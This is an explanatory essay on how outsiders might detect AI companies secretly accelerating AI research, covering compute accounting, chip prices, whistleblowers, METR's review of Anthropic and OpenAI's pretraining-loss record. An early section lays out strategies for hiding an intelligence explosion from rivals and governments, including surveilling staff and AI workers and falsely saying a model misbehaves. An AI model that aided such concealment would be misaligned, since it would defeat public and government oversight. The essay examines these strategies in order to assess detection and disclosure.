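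The idea's proponent thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to use. Outsiders would have to know how heavily customers use each model and how much compute each model needs. A company that was secretly accelerating could also learn to make small models that need little compute but match its rivals' best ones. If serving the same customers then took a third as much compute, it would use 27 of the 100 units instead of 80, leaving 73 for internal work. Outsiders relying on the old figure would still calculate 20. The company could also withhold its best model by telling the public that the model misbehaved and needed more work.

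Some of the missing numbers are becoming easier to estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a new tool for studying ChatGPT use, based on data about 8.3 million messages. But Bogaart and colleagues warn that inference can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests, so a count of H100-equivalents may badly understate how many customers a newer data center can serve. Even if the remainder were measured accurately, it would have innocent explanations, such as spare capacity for busy hours, safety testing, or generating training data.

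The rental price of chips is useful evidence because no single AI company controls it. Todd reasons that if AI could do valuable research, companies would bid up the price of the chips it runs on. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Popular coding products could also have caused this rise, and outsiders cannot tell from a market price which company is behind it.

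### A secret speedup and the people who know

Outsiders learned of the Soviet biological weapons program from people, after its buildings had not revealed it. But according to an argument from 2025, AI could make this kind of exposure less likely. The argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI could surpass people in nearly every field, perhaps within months.

A company might hide AI acceleration because it feared that rivals would steal the system or race harder to catch up, or that its own government would shut it down or take it over. The usual objection is that too many employees would know, but fewer would need to know if a few senior researchers directed thousands of AI workers and junior staff moved to other projects. A company can monitor everything an AI worker writes, erase its memory and question it in ways that no human employee would accept. AI could also watch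 the remaining staff for signs of a leak and give each person only the information needed for a task.

Even if an employee did speak out, a claim that AI is speeding up research would be weak evidence, because such claims are common and people have heard a lot of hype. If employees would make this claim 90% of the time at accelerating companies and 60% of the time at others, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Pointing to enormous data centers would add little, because they are already well known.

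The first serious objection is that AI companies need to keep raising enormous sums, and investors want to see users and revenue. The argument's proponent put the cost of an intelligence explosion very roughly at $10 billion to $100 billion, and suggested that a company could pay for it by selling weaker models or by working privately with a few rich industries, such as finance. In 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter, so a leading company might be able to afford the lower end of that range from its ordinary budget. But it would still have to explain to investors why its products were no longer improving as fast as its spending grew.

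Besides earning revenue from customers, a company may need to see how they use its latest model in order to improve it. A public product also attracts talented staff, though hiring matters less if AI does more of the work.

A company that withheld its strongest AI model would give up sales in return for a research lead that might not last. Customers can leave within days if a rival sells a better model, and cheap models from other companies already do much of what the best ones do. Critics also doubt that progress would come in a sudden leap large enough to make up for the lost sales. If only one or two companies had the resources for an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch.

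Leaks may be the hardest problem for the company. Foreign intelligence services would have good reason to spy on it, and employees who thought the project was dangerous would have a strong motive to leak information. Moving most of the research staff to other work would also attract attention. The proponent accepts much of this and considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

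Competition seems the strongest of these objections while several companies are close together. It would weaken if one company got far ahead, because that company could sell a model slightly better than its rivals' best and keep its more capable models private. The company would also need to keep the secret for only a few months. A smaller speedup, such as a doubling of the pace of research, needs even less concealment, because the company can keep releasing models and raising money as usual.

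How much outsiders can infer from silence depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each informed employee has a 0.3% chance of leaking solid evidence in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 95% with 1,000 such employees but 14% with 50, so a year of silence would be reassuring in the first case and mean very little in the second.

A whistleblower with documents would be far more convincing than one with only a story. Research logs, internal test results or a large body of correspondence would be hard to fake or explain innocently. Companies also guard these records most closely. When Anthropic gave METR access in 2026, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

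## What measurement inside the companies found in 2026

In November 2026, two sets of figures from inside leading AI companies became public. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In both cases, the measured pace rose sharply at some point in the preceding 14 months. With these figures, it is possible to ask what someone watching data centers would have seen at the time.

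### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mainly for analyzing the data.

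In a statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR called its access to Anthropic's information unprecedented. That information included test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR presumably had to accept many of the figures as Anthropic's staff had recorded them.

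The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 30 points above should score 95%. Analysts fit the formula to many models and tests at once, which puts all the models on one scale even if they took different tests. Harder tests are used to distinguish between models once an easy test no longer does.

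METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

That interval covers uncertainty within one way of analyzing the scores. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear answers. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

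When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case part of the speedup is an artifact, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading. A third possible reason is that OpenAI's reasoning models sped up the industry's progress in autumn 2024, within METR's baseline period, and a faster baseline makes any later speedup look smaller.

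All these ratios also depend on the index's scale. Ten points near the top may represent more or less improvement than ten points lower down. A doubling on the index could be less than a doubling in anything people care about if points have become easier to gain, or more if they have become harder.

### What the released models showed

The internal models' scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz grants that the scores of the released models alone could support that reading. Including the internal models also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier document that Anthropic published with a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

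Anthropic estimated that Mythos scored almost 6 points above the company's earlier trend. A single jump of that size would raise one year's progress from 15 points to 21, and a straight line fitted to that year would show a pace 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep. On this reading, the speedup was real and lasting but smaller than the headline figure.

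Anthropic also said at the time that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in Mythos to human research, not AI assistance. If so, human research produced at least some of the measured acceleration.

As nostalgebraist points out, outsiders could see Anthropic's break in the ordinary Epoch index, without AECI or any internal model. But well-informed people still underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5. This supports reading what companies publish, but it depended on Anthropic's disclosure rather than on detection from outside.

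### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

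METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the rise, because it had Anthropic's training compute figures and could compare their growth before and after the break. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year (4-fold from chips and 3-fold from software), so doubling the pace would mean growing 144-fold. If software still contributed 3-fold, training compute would have to grow 48-fold in a year. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold.

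If the speedup came entirely from software instead, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year, 3.3 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. The figure is 2.6 if the normal rate is 10-fold. Cotra gets a similar range, about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then estimates how much AI sped up the researchers' work. If labor and research compute matter equally in finding better methods, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, which is very uncertain. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and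 Cotra's figure could easily have been 5 or 20.

All of this assumes that research compute kept growing at its usual rate. Tadepalli expects a company to give faster researchers more chips, and calculates that accounting for the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

A rough calculation, not Tadepalli's, shows why the correction is so large. In Greenblatt's model of labor and compute, tripling the speed of software progress takes 7.4 times the labor if research compute stays on its old path. If research compute grows in step with labor, tripling both is enough. Labor then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI.

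METR and Tadepalli may both be right. METR's finding is about the growth of training compute, while Tadepalli considers all research compute, including the experiments that come before a large training run. They may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole speedup in the sense that none of it would have happened without AI. But limiting the chips would still remove much of it. Tadepalli is interested in how much of the speedup such a limit would remove, and takes the result to favor regulations that restrict research compute.

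### What Anthropic told the public in August

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published its own in a public risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

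METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the same report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

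The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have assumed the factor was 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have learned that the company was unsure.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling the risks of stronger models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

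METR's official position was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The margin of error on the estimates of 1.97 was many times larger than their 0.03 distance from 2, so nobody could have said with confidence which side of 2 the company was on.

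### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI mostly comes from training models to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore track how well they do it. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

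Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the actual second token, and so on through n tokens of text outside its training data. A model that assigned every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

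OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures by release date, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate.

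The older rate averages two very different periods. GPT-4 was 0.08 below GPT-3.5, which is about as much as the whole fall on the fitted line before February 2026. Then progress nearly stopped. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The factor of seven therefore compares the recent fall with a baseline drawn largely from a period of almost no progress.

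The post also warns that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. If the new method cut the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. An equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide two years of progress at the older rate and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's whole shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

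### Two years of work arriving at once

Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used.

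On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, put two years of ordinary human research into one model, and then trained successively larger ones. The timing fits, since gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation that any other has to improve on, but does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

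Several details support gw. Loss had already fallen a long way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, before AI was doing any significant research. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made larger than its other models of the time, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could evidently lower its loss with a bigger model well before 2026. Pachocki also writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that AI had not yet produced one.

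The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would average about 0.04 a year if spread evenly from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026. That is twice the older fitted rate but only about a quarter of the newer one. A backlog could therefore account for most of the break, though AI may have helped clear the backlog.

If gw is right that the fall in loss comes from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips. If AI is finding the improvements, the fall should continue or steepen. The internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so there was no sign of a slowdown yet, but one more model is weak evidence. OpenAI could help distinguish between the explanations by publishing the training compute for each model, or by retraining old and new recipes with the same amount of compute.

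Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR note of December 5 about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when two capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. A model's capability score depends on both this gain and its pretraining, so one of these can improve without the score leaving its trend. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

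The measures had disagreed in the opposite direction before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had similar pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress, and almost none of it showed in the loss.

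### Would images or power data have shown either change?

Satellite images of Anthropic's data centers probably would not have revealed the speedup from AI. This is an inference from METR's finding on training compute, not from checking old images. If the speedup made little or no difference to how fast training compute grew, an observer would have seen much the same growth without it, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Power data would have added little, since a chip uses much the same electricity whether a person or an AI thought of the experiment it is running.

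If Tadepalli's account is right, outsiders have a better chance of detecting acceleration. Suppose that research normally uses 60% of a company's chips and customers use 40%. If the company triples its research compute by adding chips, its total rises to 2.2 times what it would have been. If total compute normally grows fourfold a year, that puts the company nearly seven months ahead of schedule. A careful count of chips might detect this if it included rented chips as well as those at famous data center campuses. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, so anyone who noticed the extra chips would probably have assumed they were for customers.

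OpenAI's case is more mixed. Larger training runs need chips, and outsiders did see OpenAI's capacity grow. At Abilene, two buildings were working in April 2026 and six by September. But the break in the loss record came in February, before four of those six buildings were in use. If OpenAI already had spare chips, it could also have started a larger run without opening a new building. Outsiders could not see any of the research that had piled up over two years.

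Using chips to estimate OpenAI's pretraining progress would have misled outsiders well before that. The company's spending on compute grew about threefold a year, but its pretraining loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Outsiders would have inferred steady progress during nearly three years when there was very little, and then missed the sudden improvement.

Images and chip counts are more useful for testing explanations of a speedup that somebody else has reported than for discovering one. Once METR had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, outside estimates of Anthropic's compute were enough to make a 48-fold growth in training compute look very unlikely. With good estimates of OpenAI's chips, someone could similarly check whether gw's larger runs were possible on the proposed dates.

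### Publishing the numbers

If outsiders can't see how fast research is moving, companies can tell them. But it is difficult to choose numbers that are informative, hard to manipulate and safe to publish.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. METR's Kwa (2026) examined what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output in every economic model Kwa tried.

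Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about quality, since AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up software progress by only 46% in Greenblatt's model, unless research compute also grew.

Surveys of employees are another possible measure, and Anthropic relied on one in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, when a large speedup could come well before that. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but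 it based this judgment on other evidence.

Loss has an advantage over both because it measures the model rather than the people making it. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for these limits than compute, because a very large part of the acceleration appeared to come from using compute more efficiently.

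Publishing had a downside for OpenAI, since its competitors now know more precisely where it stands. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish too. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It included Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool.

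Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. While held at one limit, they could also look for better training methods, then move quickly once it was lifted. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that the objection is serious, because a company could have made that entire advance without getting any closer to its limit.

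Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.80 per token, with four characters to a token, and another's has a loss of 0.95, with five characters to a token. The first model looks better, but its loss per character is 0.20 and the other's is 0.19. Measuring loss per character solves that problem, but the test texts would still differ, because each company would want to use private material that its models had never seen. This difference would matter a great deal for an agreed limit, but Mowshowitz thinks it need not matter at first, since people most need to know each company's own trend.

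To tell whether AI caused an improvement, outsiders need records of who did the research and how many chips they used, because neither loss nor a capability index can show this. Anthropic proposed in September that companies report this information, among other things.

A company can show its evidence to an outside evaluator without publishing all of it, but then the public has to trust the evaluator. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions, which covered most of the best evidence, as removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but it would apply whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak, so readers can infer very little from the redactions.

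METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment because they can't see the redacted evidence.

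Another option is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz supports. Legislators could then read the full report without competitors seeing it, as long as nobody in Congress leaked it.
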